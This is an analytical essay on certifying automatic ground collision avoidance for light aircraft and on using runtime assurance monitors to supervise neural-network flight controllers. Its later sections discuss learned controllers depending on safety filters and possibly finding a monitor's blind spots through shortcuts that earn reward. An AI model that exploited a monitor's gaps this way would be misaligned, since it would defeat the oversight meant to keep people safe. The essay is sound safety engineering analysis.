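The most detailed plan for approving the system is the July 2024 roadmap that LeClair and colleagues at Blackbird Aerospace wrote for the FAA. It is not FAA policy, so it does not bind the agency or applicants. The team included test pilots and engineers who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems. They limited the plan to single-engine piston aircraft with a maximum weight of 6,000 pounds, because these aircraft have the least restrictive requirements and often fly into terrain.

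The current rules for such aircraft specify a safety outcome and let each applicant propose a way to achieve it. LeClair and colleagues built their proposal mostly from existing guidance for autopilots, terrain warnings, navigation databases and the equipment that prevents midair collisions between airliners.

### Keeping the autopilot in charge of the controls

In the recommended design, Auto GCAS sends a request to the aircraft's certified autopilot, as a navigation system does to request a turn, and never moves the control surfaces itself. The autopilot flies the manoeuvre within its own limits on how far and how fast the controls may move. The part of the autopilot that enforces those limits is separate from Auto GCAS, so a fault in Auto GCAS can't remove them. LeClair and colleagues call this functional independence.

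The separation matters because autopilots can fail violently. In a servo hardover, a fault drives one of the autopilot's motors to its mechanical stop at full speed. FAA rules forbid any design in which a single malfunction can do this in more than one axis, and a ground collision recovery has to control both pitch and roll. With functional independence, the worst single fault in Auto GCAS is a "command hardover", in which the system commands an unnecessary manoeuvre and the autopilot flies it at normal rates. The pilot can disconnect or overpower the autopilot.

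The FAA grades failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and requires more severe failures to be rarer. For this class of aircraft, a major failure may occur no more than about once in 10,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 100,000 and a catastrophic one once in a million. LeClair and colleagues argue that a command hardover is major, while a servo hardover in several axes would be hazardous.

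However, functional independence limits only how violent the manoeuvre is, and even a smooth turn can fly the aircraft into a hillside. On a clear day, an alert pilot would probably notice and cancel such a turn. In cloud, the pilot must first check the instruments to find out whether the system is wrong. LeClair and colleagues accept that the true severity lies somewhere between major and hazardous, and they therefore require distinctive alerts and an emergency procedure in the flight manual.

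A random fault will usually occur while the pilot is alert enough to stop a false recovery. The difficult case is a pilot who has learned to trust the system and lets the false recovery continue.

The gentler controls also make the system act sooner. Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, compared with 5 g in the F-16's recovery. Based on limited flight testing, LeClair and colleagues judged that an activation with 4 to 10 seconds of available reaction time would be acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot, compared with the F-16's limit of 1.5 seconds. They also found that the system needed less g than engineers had expected if it could turn away from terrain as well as climb over it.

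Ending a recovery can also create a hazard. The F-16 returns control to the pilot immediately, but a private pilot may still be confused. LeClair and colleagues recommend that the autopilot normally stay engaged and keep climbing on the heading at which the recovery ended. They advise against levelling off, because the aircraft might fly back towards the mountain it had been climbing to clear.

### The risk ratio

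To weigh the crashes prevented against those caused, LeClair and colleagues use the risk ratio, a measure from air traffic collision avoidance. It divides the risk of collision with the system by the risk without it:

risk ratio = (unpreventable + unresolved + induced collisions) / collisions without the system.

One sentence in the roadmap inverts the risk ratio, but the equations divide the risk with the system by the risk without it. A ratio below one therefore means a net gain in safety.

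An unpreventable collision is one the system was not designed to prevent, such as a crash on landing while the system is on standby. In an unresolved collision, the system activates but fails to save the aircraft. An induced collision happens when a faulty activation causes the system to fly a safe aircraft into danger.

Suppose a fleet would have 100 ground collisions without Auto GCAS. Twenty of them are unpreventable. The system acts in the other 80, prevents 76 and fails in four. It also causes six collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The risk ratio is

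(20 + 4 + 6) / 100 = 0.30,

so the fleet has 70 percent fewer collisions. The system would stop being worthwhile if it caused 76 collisions, as many as it prevented.

Even a perfect recovery system could not get the ratio below 0.20 in this example, because of the crashes it is not designed to prevent. Extending protection closer to the runway would lower that minimum, but it would also expose more normal landings to mistaken activations, which could raise the induced part of the ratio.

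### The proposed limits

LeClair and colleagues propose these limits per flight hour:

| Event | Severity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | Minor | 10⁻³ (one in 1,000 hours) |
| Unresolved collision | Catastrophic | 10⁻³ (one in 1,000 hours) |
| Faulty activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000 hours) |
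| Faulty activation that creates a collision risk en route | Hazardous | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000 hours) |

The permitted rate of nuisance activations increases as the aircraft flies lower, up to one every ten hours for an aircraft that flies continuously about 500 feet above mountains.

The figures come from FAA guidance for TCAS, the equipment that tells airline pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft. The FAA accepts a small chance that TCAS will give a false instruction, so it has already approved a safety system that can create a hazard. For the most demanding class of small aircraft, a hazardous failure must normally occur less than once in ten million hours. The TCAS limit near airports is a thousand times looser.

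TCAS is an imperfect precedent. It only advises the pilot, who can ignore a bad instruction, whereas Auto GCAS starts the manoeuvre itself. Also, the TCAS limit applies to every false instruction caused by a fault, while the proposed Auto GCAS limit applies only to faulty activations that put the aircraft at risk of a collision, so it permits more faults overall.

It makes little sense to set the limit on unresolved collisions per flight hour. Fatal accidents of all kinds happen about once in 100,000 hours, so even a system that failed in every emergency would easily meet a limit of one unresolved fatal collision in 1,000 hours. In the TCAS guidance, the same figure limits how often the equipment may be unreliable or unavailable, which makes sense to measure by the hour.

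LeClair and colleagues justify the 10⁻³ figure differently, by considering each activation. They take a situation in which one flight in 1,000 would hit the ground, and reason that the system must fail less often than the pilot would. This makes 10⁻³ a demanding standard, because the system must succeed in at least 999 of every 1,000 recoveries.

The standard may be too strict for true emergencies. An unconscious pilot in a dive will almost certainly die, so a system that failed one time in ten would still save nine lives in ten. The standard is more suitable for activations in which the pilot would probably have recovered anyway. A regulator would need to know how many activations of each kind occur before choosing a limit.

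At one point the roadmap also proposes that the system's chance of success exceed the pilot's chance of crashing. Taken literally, that would be a mistake, because if pilots would crash 10 percent of the time, a system that succeeded 20 percent of the time would pass despite crashing eight times as often. The later version, which compares the system's failures with the pilot's, is correct.

### Whether the limits guarantee a net gain

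The limit on induced risk can be tested using the fleet in the worked example. At the baseline of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, with 26.2 percent of them preventable, the fleet would have 80 preventable crashes in about 31 million hours.

In 31 million hours, the en route limit allows 310 faulty activations that create a collision risk. The system prevents 76 crashes, so it produces a net gain only if fewer than 76 of those activations end in a crash, which means pilots have to survive more than three quarters of them. If all the flying took place near airports, the limit would allow 3,100 such activations, and pilots would have to survive about 97.5 percent of them.

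LeClair and colleagues correctly state that the system must prevent more collisions than it causes, but they support the limits with a higher accident rate. An FAA circular they cite estimates that light single-engine aircraft in restricted visibility have one fatal accident per 10,000 hours from operational and airframe causes. If 26.2 percent of those were preventable too, the system could prevent up to 2.6 crashes per 100,000 hours of such flying. It would then prevent more crashes than it caused, even if every faulty activation allowed by the en route limit were fatal. The circular's accident rate doesn't apply to flying in clear weather, where there are fewer crashes to prevent.

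The case for the limits depends on how often pilots would survive a faulty activation, which neither Blackbird's flight tests nor the University of Tulsa's simulations measured. Pilots may well survive most of them, because the manoeuvre is gentle, it usually includes a climb, and there is a disconnect switch.

The limits are also only maximums, and a good system could do much better. If the F-16 system has caused no crashes, it probably causes fewer than one every 300,000 hours, though the F-16 has a redundant flight control computer and a light aircraft doesn't.

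The average risk per flight hour can hide a much higher risk in particular places. According to LeClair and colleagues, inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data caused nearly all the major or hazardous faults first found in the military systems. A false mountain on the map, for example, could trigger a recovery every time an aircraft flies near it, so a pilot based at the nearest airfield would face far more risk than the average.

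### Controlling how the software is written

As with the F-16, test flying alone can't show that the system is safe enough. To show that it meets the en route limit, engineers would need about 300,000 flight hours without a dangerous activation. Aviation regulators therefore also control how developers write and check the software.

The degree of control, called the design assurance level, runs from A, the strictest, to E. LeClair and colleagues conclude that Auto GCAS on a light aircraft needs level C. Developers at that level must trace the software back to its requirements and run tests that execute every statement in the code. Level B also requires tests of every branch.

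A hazardous failure normally calls for level B on a larger aircraft, but on small single-engine aircraft the FAA requires level C for both major and hazardous failures. Developers must therefore write the software with the same care whether a faulty activation is classed as major or hazardous, though the disagreement still affects how rare the failure has to be.

Level C is not an estimate of how often the software will fail. A logic error may have no effect for years and then appear every time a particular set of conditions occurs. The Level C process also can't correct a bad requirement. Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one sensor, and more thorough testing of each line of code would not by itself have revealed that flaw.

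LeClair and colleagues recommend running large numbers of randomised simulations to look for unsafe behaviour, and repeating runs to see which errors matter most. These simulations can find combinations of hazards that a flight test would never reach, but only if the hazards are included in the simulation.

### Two evaluations of the same software

NASA's EVAA (Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture) contains a ground collision avoidance system that can climb straight ahead or while turning left or right. Blackbird flew one release of the software on a research aircraft, and the University of Tulsa tested a different release with simulations and recorded flights.

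| | Blackbird's flight tests | University of Tulsa's study |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Research aircraft with a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle | Simulated Cessna 172 and recorded flights by real ones |
| Amount of testing | 53 sorties, 61.3 hours | 64,493 simulations and 3,377 hours of recorded flight |
| Protection | Avoided terrain in re-created accidents | Avoided terrain in 98.45 percent of simulated activations |
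| Unneeded activations | Few, though pilots objected to some | At least one activation in 34.05 percent of flight segments |

The Tulsa protection result is a percentage of activations rather than of all the simulations. The simulations used an autopilot to fly the Cessna towards the ground in southern California. The system activated 49,804 times and failed to prevent 771 crashes. In nearly all the remaining simulations, the system never activated and the aircraft didn't crash. Hook and colleagues discarded one run in which the system missed a collision, because the aircraft had started too close to the terrain.

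The simulations also excluded any starting position that would have triggered the system immediately. This is a fair way to test whether the system acts in time, but it leaves out cases where a pilot gets into trouble very suddenly. The simulated aircraft carried only one person and was fairly light, which helps it climb. The 98.45 percent success rate therefore applies to the chosen conditions, and the rate in real emergencies could be lower.

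Many of the failures happened near stalling speed or over mountains, where a light aircraft has little ability to climb. Left-turning recoveries failed 3.38 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as right-turning ones. Earlier simulations had found that the software predicted left turns less accurately than right turns, so better tuning might prevent some of these crashes.

A failure rate of 1.55 percent would easily meet the proposed limit if it applied per flight hour, but would be about 15 times too high if it applied per activation. The FAA therefore has a practical reason to settle which it means.

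For the nuisance study, Hook and colleagues used position reports that Cessna 172s broadcast near Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. EVAA would have taken control 6,757 times, or about twice an hour. None of the aircraft was known to have hit the ground on these flights.

The percentage of affected flights is, if anything, too low. The team split a flight into separate segments wherever its data had a gap of more than 30 seconds, and the average segment lasted only about 25 minutes. A complete flight could include several segments, and therefore more chances of an activation.

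Blackbird's tests were much shorter, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. At two activations an hour, the team would have seen more than 120 in 61 hours. The difference is probably due largely to the kind of flying. Many of the aircraft near Van Nuys were on training flights, repeatedly touching down and taking off again. EVAA ignores danger inside a rectangle around each known runway, but most of the activations happened just outside it, as aircraft lined up to land. Blackbird's pilots also flew near airports, but they were testing the system rather than practising landings for hours.

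The Tulsa study also had worse data. The broadcasts gave position and speed about once a second, and the researchers had to calculate the bank angle and fill in the gaps without wind data. Position errors sometimes made an aircraft appear to have left the runway, and in a few flights the recorded altitude suddenly fell almost to zero. An onboard system would have better data, so it should produce fewer false activations.

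The two teams also counted nuisances differently. Blackbird relied on its pilots' opinions, while the Tulsa totals included every activation. Hook and colleagues looked at individual flights and found that some activations were justified, including several during practice emergency landings away from a runway. They didn't review all 6,757, so the number of nuisances is unknown.

Even so, the Tulsa result is strong evidence of a problem around airports. Turning off the runway rectangles for one month of data raised the number of activations from 1,819 to 3,482, so the rectangles suppress about half of all activations. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing the system within a set distance of a runway instead. That would probably prevent many more activations, but it would also remove protection from pilots who are about to crash during an approach.

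In most simulated recoveries, the aircraft cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, so the system could have waited longer. The choice to recover early therefore partly explains both the high protection rate and the high nuisance rate.

### When a nuisance becomes a hazard

LeClair and colleagues classify nuisance activations as minor and leave them out of the risk ratio. They define a nuisance as an activation that needs no quick response from the pilot, and anything that could become dangerous without one belongs in a more serious class. This is consistent, but engineers must then show that each kind of early activation is harmless.

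The frequency of unneeded activations in the Tulsa study makes that difficult. A perfect system would prevent about 0.26 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. A system with two unneeded activations an hour would cause that many if only one in about 780,000 of them ended in a fatal crash. Hook and colleagues warn that an automatic manoeuvre during take-off or landing could endanger the aircraft, and most of the activations they found were near runways.

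At the proposed cruise limit of one nuisance activation in 1,000 hours, the same calculation gives one crash in about 390 activations. A gentle climb at a safe height should be far less dangerous than that. Reducing nuisance activations therefore also helps meet the do-no-harm requirement.

The existing standard for terrain warnings is too early to use for timing an automatic takeover. In a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, it allows a warning more than 30 seconds before the last safe moment to pull up. In a shallow cruise descent of 250 feet per minute, it requires one at least 51 seconds before. Pilots may tolerate a spoken warning that early, but they would hardly accept an automatic takeover.

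Blackbird's flights confirmed the weakness, because every activation met the standard's rule against premature alerts, including those that the test pilots considered nuisances and some caused by system errors. LeClair and colleagues therefore keep the standard's clearance heights but not its timing. In cruise, a recovery must clear the ground by 200 feet, and the system must not activate during normal flight at 500 feet. Near an airport, those heights are 100 and 250 feet.

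These heights conflict with the manuals of some existing autopilots. On the Piper Cherokee, for instance, the pilot must disengage Garmin's GFC 500 below 800 feet except during an approach. An applicant would have to show that the autopilot can safely fly an emergency recovery below the manual's limit, and then get the manual changed. LeClair and colleagues expect this to be possible because manufacturers already have exceptions for other emergency functions.

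### What the FAA has approved instead

By early December 2026, no company appeared to have announced that it had applied for or received approval for Auto GCAS on a light civil aircraft. The FAA accepted revised certification standards for small aircraft that November. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) lists stall behaviour, structures and electrical systems among their subjects, but not ground collision avoidance.

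However, the FAA has approved a system that takes over the whole aircraft. Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, communicates with air traffic control and lands. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that Autoland was first certified on the Piper M600 SLS in May 2020 and is now available on more than 15 models.

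Four of those models gained approval in 2026, including the first twin-engine jets. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that U.S. and European regulators have both approved the system for a Pilatus turboprop. Passengers on the Epic E1000 AX can start it from several places in the cabin, according to *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026).

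LeClair and colleagues treat Autoland as a precedent because the FAA has allowed an automatic system to engage an autopilot in an emergency. They assume the FAA would be similarly flexible about redundancy for Auto GCAS, because the pilot is likely to die if nothing intervenes.

Autoland has to do much more than Auto GCAS, but determining when it should take over is easier. It is meant for a pilot who can no longer fly, so it rarely has to override one who is deliberately flying low. If it activates by mistake at cruising altitude, the pilot should have minutes to notice and cancel it. Auto GCAS must determine within seconds whether a pilot who is still moving the controls has made a fatal mistake. Autoland's approval shows that regulators will accept an automatic takeover, but not how many false takeovers they would accept near the ground.

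Autoland also did not need a long record of rescues to be approved. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which ended in a safe landing. One success is almost no evidence of the true success rate, so the approvals must have been based on the design, analysis and testing. An applicant for Auto GCAS could use the same basis, and could also cite the F-16's saves as evidence that automatic recovery can work.

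Autoland wouldn't prevent most of the crashes Auto GCAS is designed to stop. A disoriented pilot may keep flying until impact, so the aircraft never detects the lack of interaction that would trigger Autoland, and a passenger may not realise anything is wrong.

Autoland's spread also suggests that approval alone wouldn't bring Auto GCAS to the pilots who need it most. Walsh reports that nearly 250 of the more than 2,500 aircraft with Autoland received it after delivery, so about nine in ten had it when new. Most of the light aircraft that will be flying in ten years have probably already been built. The roadmap's option of adding Auto GCAS to an existing certified autopilot is therefore especially important, provided that owners can afford it.

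## What changes when the pilot is a learned controller

Engineers can't verify a fighter pilot, because they can't list every situation the pilot might meet and prove what the pilot will do in each. The Auto GCAS team didn't try, and their monitor has still rescued pilots who had stopped flying the aircraft. A neural network is also hard to verify, so the obvious next step is to replace the pilot with a network and keep the monitor.

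Hobbs and colleagues make this argument most fully. Hobbs worked on Auto GCAS, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that paid for the system's final development. They point out that the monitor's design doesn't depend on what produces the commands, so verifying the monitor gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the controller is retrained. In the ideal case, the aircraft stays safe whatever the controller does.

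The alternative to runtime assurance is to verify the neural network itself. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that testing an autonomous controller by traditional methods could take hundreds of billions of hours. Hobbs and Li conclude that runtime assurance is the most likely near-term way to certify such controllers, until engineers can prove how neural networks behave.

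The argument relies partly on a theorem that covers any controller, but only in a mathematical model. It also relies on the F-16's record in real flying, where a human was the primary controller on every flight.

### From the F-16 to an industry standard

Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, trace civil rules for autonomy directly to the F-16 work. After the F-16 research ended in 2011, NASA's team restructured the software to fit any vehicle, then added monitors for other hazards on small drones. By their account, the FAA heard of the work and called it "the golden ring for certifying autonomy". A working group at the standards body ASTM wrote up the concept as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), known as F3269. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*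 (2021), extended it beyond unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the second edition, name another ancestor of the idea in *ASTM F3269*, the Simplex architecture that control engineers proposed in 1998. Their draft used both Auto GCAS and a machine-learning autopilot as worked examples. They also warn that the standard makes an operation safe by putting limits around a complex controller, and is not a way to certify the controller itself.

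### How often the controller needs rescuing

F-16 pilots have years of training and want to live, so they rarely need the system. Between 2016 and 2020, it made about one save every 100,000 flight hours. A network trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, avoids the ground only as well as it was trained to. If a monitor catches every mistake during training, the network may never learn to avoid mistakes itself.

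The number of crashes depends on how often the controller needs rescuing as well as on how well the monitor works:

crashes per hour = rescues needed per hour × chance that a rescue fails.

| | Rescue needed once in 100,000 hours | Rescue needed every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rescue in 50 fails | One crash in 5 million hours | One crash in 50 hours |
| 1 rescue in 1,000 fails | One crash in 100 million hours | One crash in 1,000 hours |
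| Failure chance needed for one crash in a billion hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |

The last row uses the limit that Hobbs and colleagues give for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation.

Suppose a fleet of 600 aircraft flies a total of 150,000 hours a year, and the monitor fails in one rescue out of 1,000 whether the pilot is a human or a learned controller. With human pilots who need rescuing once every 100,000 hours, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every 670 years, while with a controller that needs rescuing every hour, it would lose 150 aircraft a year.

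The F-16's service record is much weaker evidence for a learned controller than for a pilot. Twelve saves without a known failure rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent. At that rate, the system would still save nearly four in five pilots who needed it, but a learned controller that needed it every hour could crash every four or five hours.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of failure stays the same when the controller changes. A pilot's fainting is unrelated to the monitor's weak spots, but a network trained alongside the monitor may find them, because a dangerous shortcut that the monitor wrongly allows can earn extra reward. The search programs in the F-16 benchmark found crashes in a similar way. If training has this effect, both numbers in the multiplication go up.

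A high demand rate does make the monitor easier to test. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need 3,000 rescues without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 fails. A controller that needs rescuing every hour would reach that number in 3,000 hours. It could fly those hours in simulation or above an artificial floor. Human pilots would need 300 million hours of ordinary flying to reach the same number, so the F-16 team had to fly dives deliberately to test the system.

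Some learned controllers need rescuing far more often than once an hour. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tests a network balancing a simulated pendulum under a safety override. When the time between commands was fixed and the network learned only the commands, the override fired on 80.6 percent of steps, so a conventional controller was in effect doing the balancing. This version of the design was deliberately restricted, and consecutive steps aren't separate emergencies, but the result shows that a system can look stable while its primary controller contributes little.

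In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether controllers trained with a safety filter come to depend on it, performing well only when it is on. They trained 880 controllers in simulation, with one of four types of filter or none, and repeated each training setup with ten random seeds. They then tested each controller 100 times, in environments with and without the filter. They concluded that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

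Leaving the filter out of training has its own drawbacks. *FAITH* (2026) found that a controller trained this way did its task less well because it hadn't adapted to being overridden. It was also slightly less safe, which the paper suggests may be because it attempted more unsafe actions.

The two results are compatible if a controller needs experience with the filter but also a reason not to rely on it. A designer can subtract reward for each intervention during training, then test the controller with the filter off. In service, the operator can count rescues and withdraw a controller that exceeds a set rate. By the formula above, limiting a controller that needs one rescue per hour to one per 1,000 hours would improve safety as much as making its monitor a thousand times more reliable.

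### One hazard, already on a map

Auto GCAS guards against collisions with the ground, which hardly moves and which the Space Shuttle had already measured. So its engineers could define danger as a condition that software can check, namely that the predicted path touches the stored terrain.

A learned controller may have a job whose dangers are much harder to define. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) raises this as a problem for runtime assurance, because engineers need a specification for the monitor that they can implement correctly. The paper also requires assurance that no failure of the learned component can make the monitor fail. Suppose one network finds other aircraft in camera images and a second steers around them. If the monitor relies on the same images and the first network misses an aircraft, the monitor will miss it too. The F-16 avoids this shared failure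 because the pilot's eyes and the terrain map fail for different reasons.

Hazards can also conflict. Pulling up to miss a ridge may take the aircraft into another aircraft's path or across a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. Engineers can build one system that considers all the hazards and picks an escape that avoids them all, but this costs much more and takes longer. They can also build a separate monitor for each hazard and deal with the most critical danger first. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but the aircraft might cross a geofence while avoiding a hill.

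NASA's EVAA software uses separate monitors. Hook and Skoog call the part that chooses between them a "moral compass". It compares the consequences of each violation and puts human life ahead of the vehicle, and safety ahead of the mission where the rules require it. Engineers have to write that ranking in advance, and each new hazard adds conflicts to settle.

The second edition of F3269 gives a stricter answer, which Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage. For every condition in which the controller will operate, the designer must provide a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery that keeps the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must build it or prevent the controller from operating in that condition.

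Auto GCAS has gaps in coverage. For example, it goes into standby when the landing gear is down. The Air Force can accept this because a competent pilot is flying the approach, and most approaches end safely without the system. An unverified network can't be relied on in the same way, so under the coverage rule it would have to hand the landing to a pilot or a certified autopilot.

### When no single escape always works

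A fighter can nearly always avoid hitting the ground by rolling upright and pulling up. Aircraft converging on the same point have no similar default maneuver, because the safe direction for each depends on what the others do.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, deal with this by always keeping a complete escape plan in memory. At each step, their system works as follows:

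1. The primary controller outputs its next command.
2. A second controller adds further commands to make a full plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe.
3. A trusted checker simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it in place of the old one and the aircraft flies its first command.
5. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the aircraft flies the next command of the plan already in memory.

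Neither controller needs verification, so both can be neural networks. Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a safe plan and the checker accepts only safe ones, the aircraft stay safe whatever the two controllers do. They simulated 15 F-16s flying across a circle towards one another. Without the checker, two aircraft flown by the networks collided. With it, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart and flew in a pattern like a roundabout.

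This removes the need for one standard recovery, but the checker needs an accurate model of every aircraft and a definition of where a plan can safely end. A car can stop at the roadside. For fast aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that don't cross, to give a human time to intervene. This plan is permanently safe only in theory, because the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel.

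As with Suplisson's optimised escapes, engineers can't flight-test every plan in advance, so the system depends more heavily on its model.

### Handing control back

When Auto GCAS returns control, a conscious pilot has seen the chevrons close, felt a 5 g pull-up and understood what nearly happened. Few pilots would push the nose straight back down. But a network with fixed weights and no memory of the recovery will output a similar command if the aircraft returns to a similar position, and the monitor may have to intervene again within seconds.

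Hobbs and colleagues distinguish designs by when they give control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, which can produce rapid switching, whereas a latched one waits for a separate condition. Auto GCAS holds its recovery until the aircraft is on a clear path, while other systems stay latched until a person resets the computer.

A recovery controller handles only the emergency, while a reversionary controller takes over the rest of the task. The F-16 needs only a recovery controller because its pilot is normally the best available controller. Once a neural network has needed two or three rescues in quick succession, a simple autopilot that can fly the aircraft home is probably a better choice.

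Current plans for learned controllers often keep a person as the last backup. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation beside a crewed one. A filter would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence. They added a safety pilot who could take over at any time, a restricted range of flight conditions, and "safety trips" that would switch off both the network and its filter. They also limited flights to daylight and clear weather, and set a minimum altitude high enough to rule out hitting terrain.

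These are sensible precautions for a first test. But if such flights went well, they would be evidence for a network supervised by both software and a skilled pilot. The F-16's arrangement is the reverse, because Auto GCAS is meant to act when the human pilot has failed.

### A limit set by human caution

The 1.5-second limit came from test pilots, who reported when a recovery stopped feeling premature. A neural network doesn't experience a recovery as premature and won't switch the monitor off because of it, so the designer of an uncrewed aircraft can set the monitor to intervene earlier.

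Only this difference clearly favours the learned controller. In the 30-degree dive of the worked example, acting with three seconds to spare instead of half a second adds about 310 m of height. That extra height would cover navigation and terrain errors that could defeat the F-16's system.

With the extra margin, the monitor acts earlier, so it intervenes more often and leaves the controller less room to work in. At three seconds, it would make much low flying impossible. The designer also has less evidence that an intervention is needed. A pilot who hasn't pulled up by the time Auto GCAS acts is probably in trouble, but a network half a second from the limit may be about to pull up exactly as it did in training.

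When there is no pilot whose judgement can set the limit, Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often the monitor acts, how much it changes the commands, and how large a safe region it leaves the controller. These measures let engineers compare two designs, but they don't provide a natural cut-off, as the pilots' judgement did. If the aircraft carries passengers or has a human supervisor, there is again a risk that people will turn off a monitor that keeps interrupting.

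### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues flight-tested their blended system, Guardrails, between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in 2026. The aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, was also a candidate for Have Leash. The five flights and 14 scenarios tested limits on g, altitude and position, separately and in combination.

| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
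| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | The commands stayed within the limit, but the measured g briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 feet | Tried to push through each | The aircraft stayed inside, with a mild bobbing motion near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll into it | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside |
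| All three kinds together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | The fence and the floor held, again with slight excesses of g |

Guardrails mixes two commands, the pilot's and that of a backup manoeuvre, which in these tests was a level turn through 180 degrees:

command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The backup's share, λ, is e^(−β*h*), where *h* is the safety margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre began now and β is a constant the designer chooses. The share is one at the limit and close to zero far from it. If the share is a half at some margin, it is a quarter at twice that margin and an eighth at three times that margin.

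Singletary and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the aircraft never leaves the safe region, whatever the pilot commands, if it starts inside, the backup manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can maintain, and the model is right. The model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind, and assumes that the nose always points in the direction of flight and that roll rate and g follow commands with a simple lag. The real controls are more complicated, which is why the measured g overshot. They argue that other research on simplified models supports practical safety on the full aircraft, and they could remove the overshoot by setting the commanded limit slightly lower.

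Success in all 14 scenarios rules out only failure rates above about one in five, though several scenarios contained more than one attempt. The flights are better evidence that the method can work on a fast, full-sized aircraft than of how reliably it works.

A person flew every scenario in the Guardrails flight tests, although the VISTA can also fly under the control of an AI pilot and Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for supervising either. A pilot who deliberately attacks the limits is a harder test than one flying normally, and in that respect is a fair substitute for a badly behaved network. But the pilot attacked in ways a person would think of, a few times per flight, while a network in training could try millions of variations.

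### Late switching or gradual blending

Singletary and colleagues object that a hard switch takes all authority from the controller and flies a fixed escape, often abandoning the task. They want aircraft and robots to be able to operate at the edge of what is safe. If a pilot held an aircraft against a floor guarded by Auto GCAS, the system would pull it up at 5 g, return control, and then repeat the recovery. Guardrails let the VISTA fly along the floor and the fence for sustained periods. Hobbs and colleagues add that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

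F-16 pilots accepted Auto GCAS because it did nothing until an alert pilot would have acted. One pilot cited by Hobbs and colleagues thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Guardrails has to start earlier, and Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that it began to act relatively far from the floor. They used pilots' comments to tune the backup manoeuvre, but the flights tested whether the limits held and did not test whether pilots would tolerate the system on a low-level mission.

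Blending is also risky when the pilot is the problem. A slack stick commands about 1 g, so mixing it equally with a 5 g recovery gives only 3 g, and pulling out of the 30-degree dive then takes about 210 m more height. Guardrails compensates by increasing the backup's share as the margin shrinks, but it then has to start intervening at a height where pilots would still consider that premature. The AFTI/F-16 team locked out the pilot's roll inputs during a recovery for a similar reason.

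Much of this reply depends on the pilot's reactions, so it is weaker when the pilot is a network. A network won't resent early resistance, and a smooth correction may disturb its task less than a sudden takeover. But switching still makes each takeover a distinct event that engineers can count, which the demand-rate calculation requires, and this advantage matters more for a network than for a human pilot. With blending, a network could rely on the backup for much of a flight without triggering a clear alarm. A designer who chooses blending should therefore record the difference between the commands the network gave and those the aircraft flew.

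Switching to a backup may also be better for training. Hamilton and colleagues compared four types of filter, and controllers learned best with one that switched to a backup at a boundary set in advance. Auto GCAS also switches, but it finds its boundary by predicting a recovery, so the result supports its use of switching but not its way of finding the boundary.

Engineers can use different methods for different limits. In the Have Leash plan, the layer closest to the network was a filter that makes small corrections. The VISTA's safety trips, which switch everything off, sat outside the filter. The filter would let the network work near its limits, and the trips would act only if the filter had failed.
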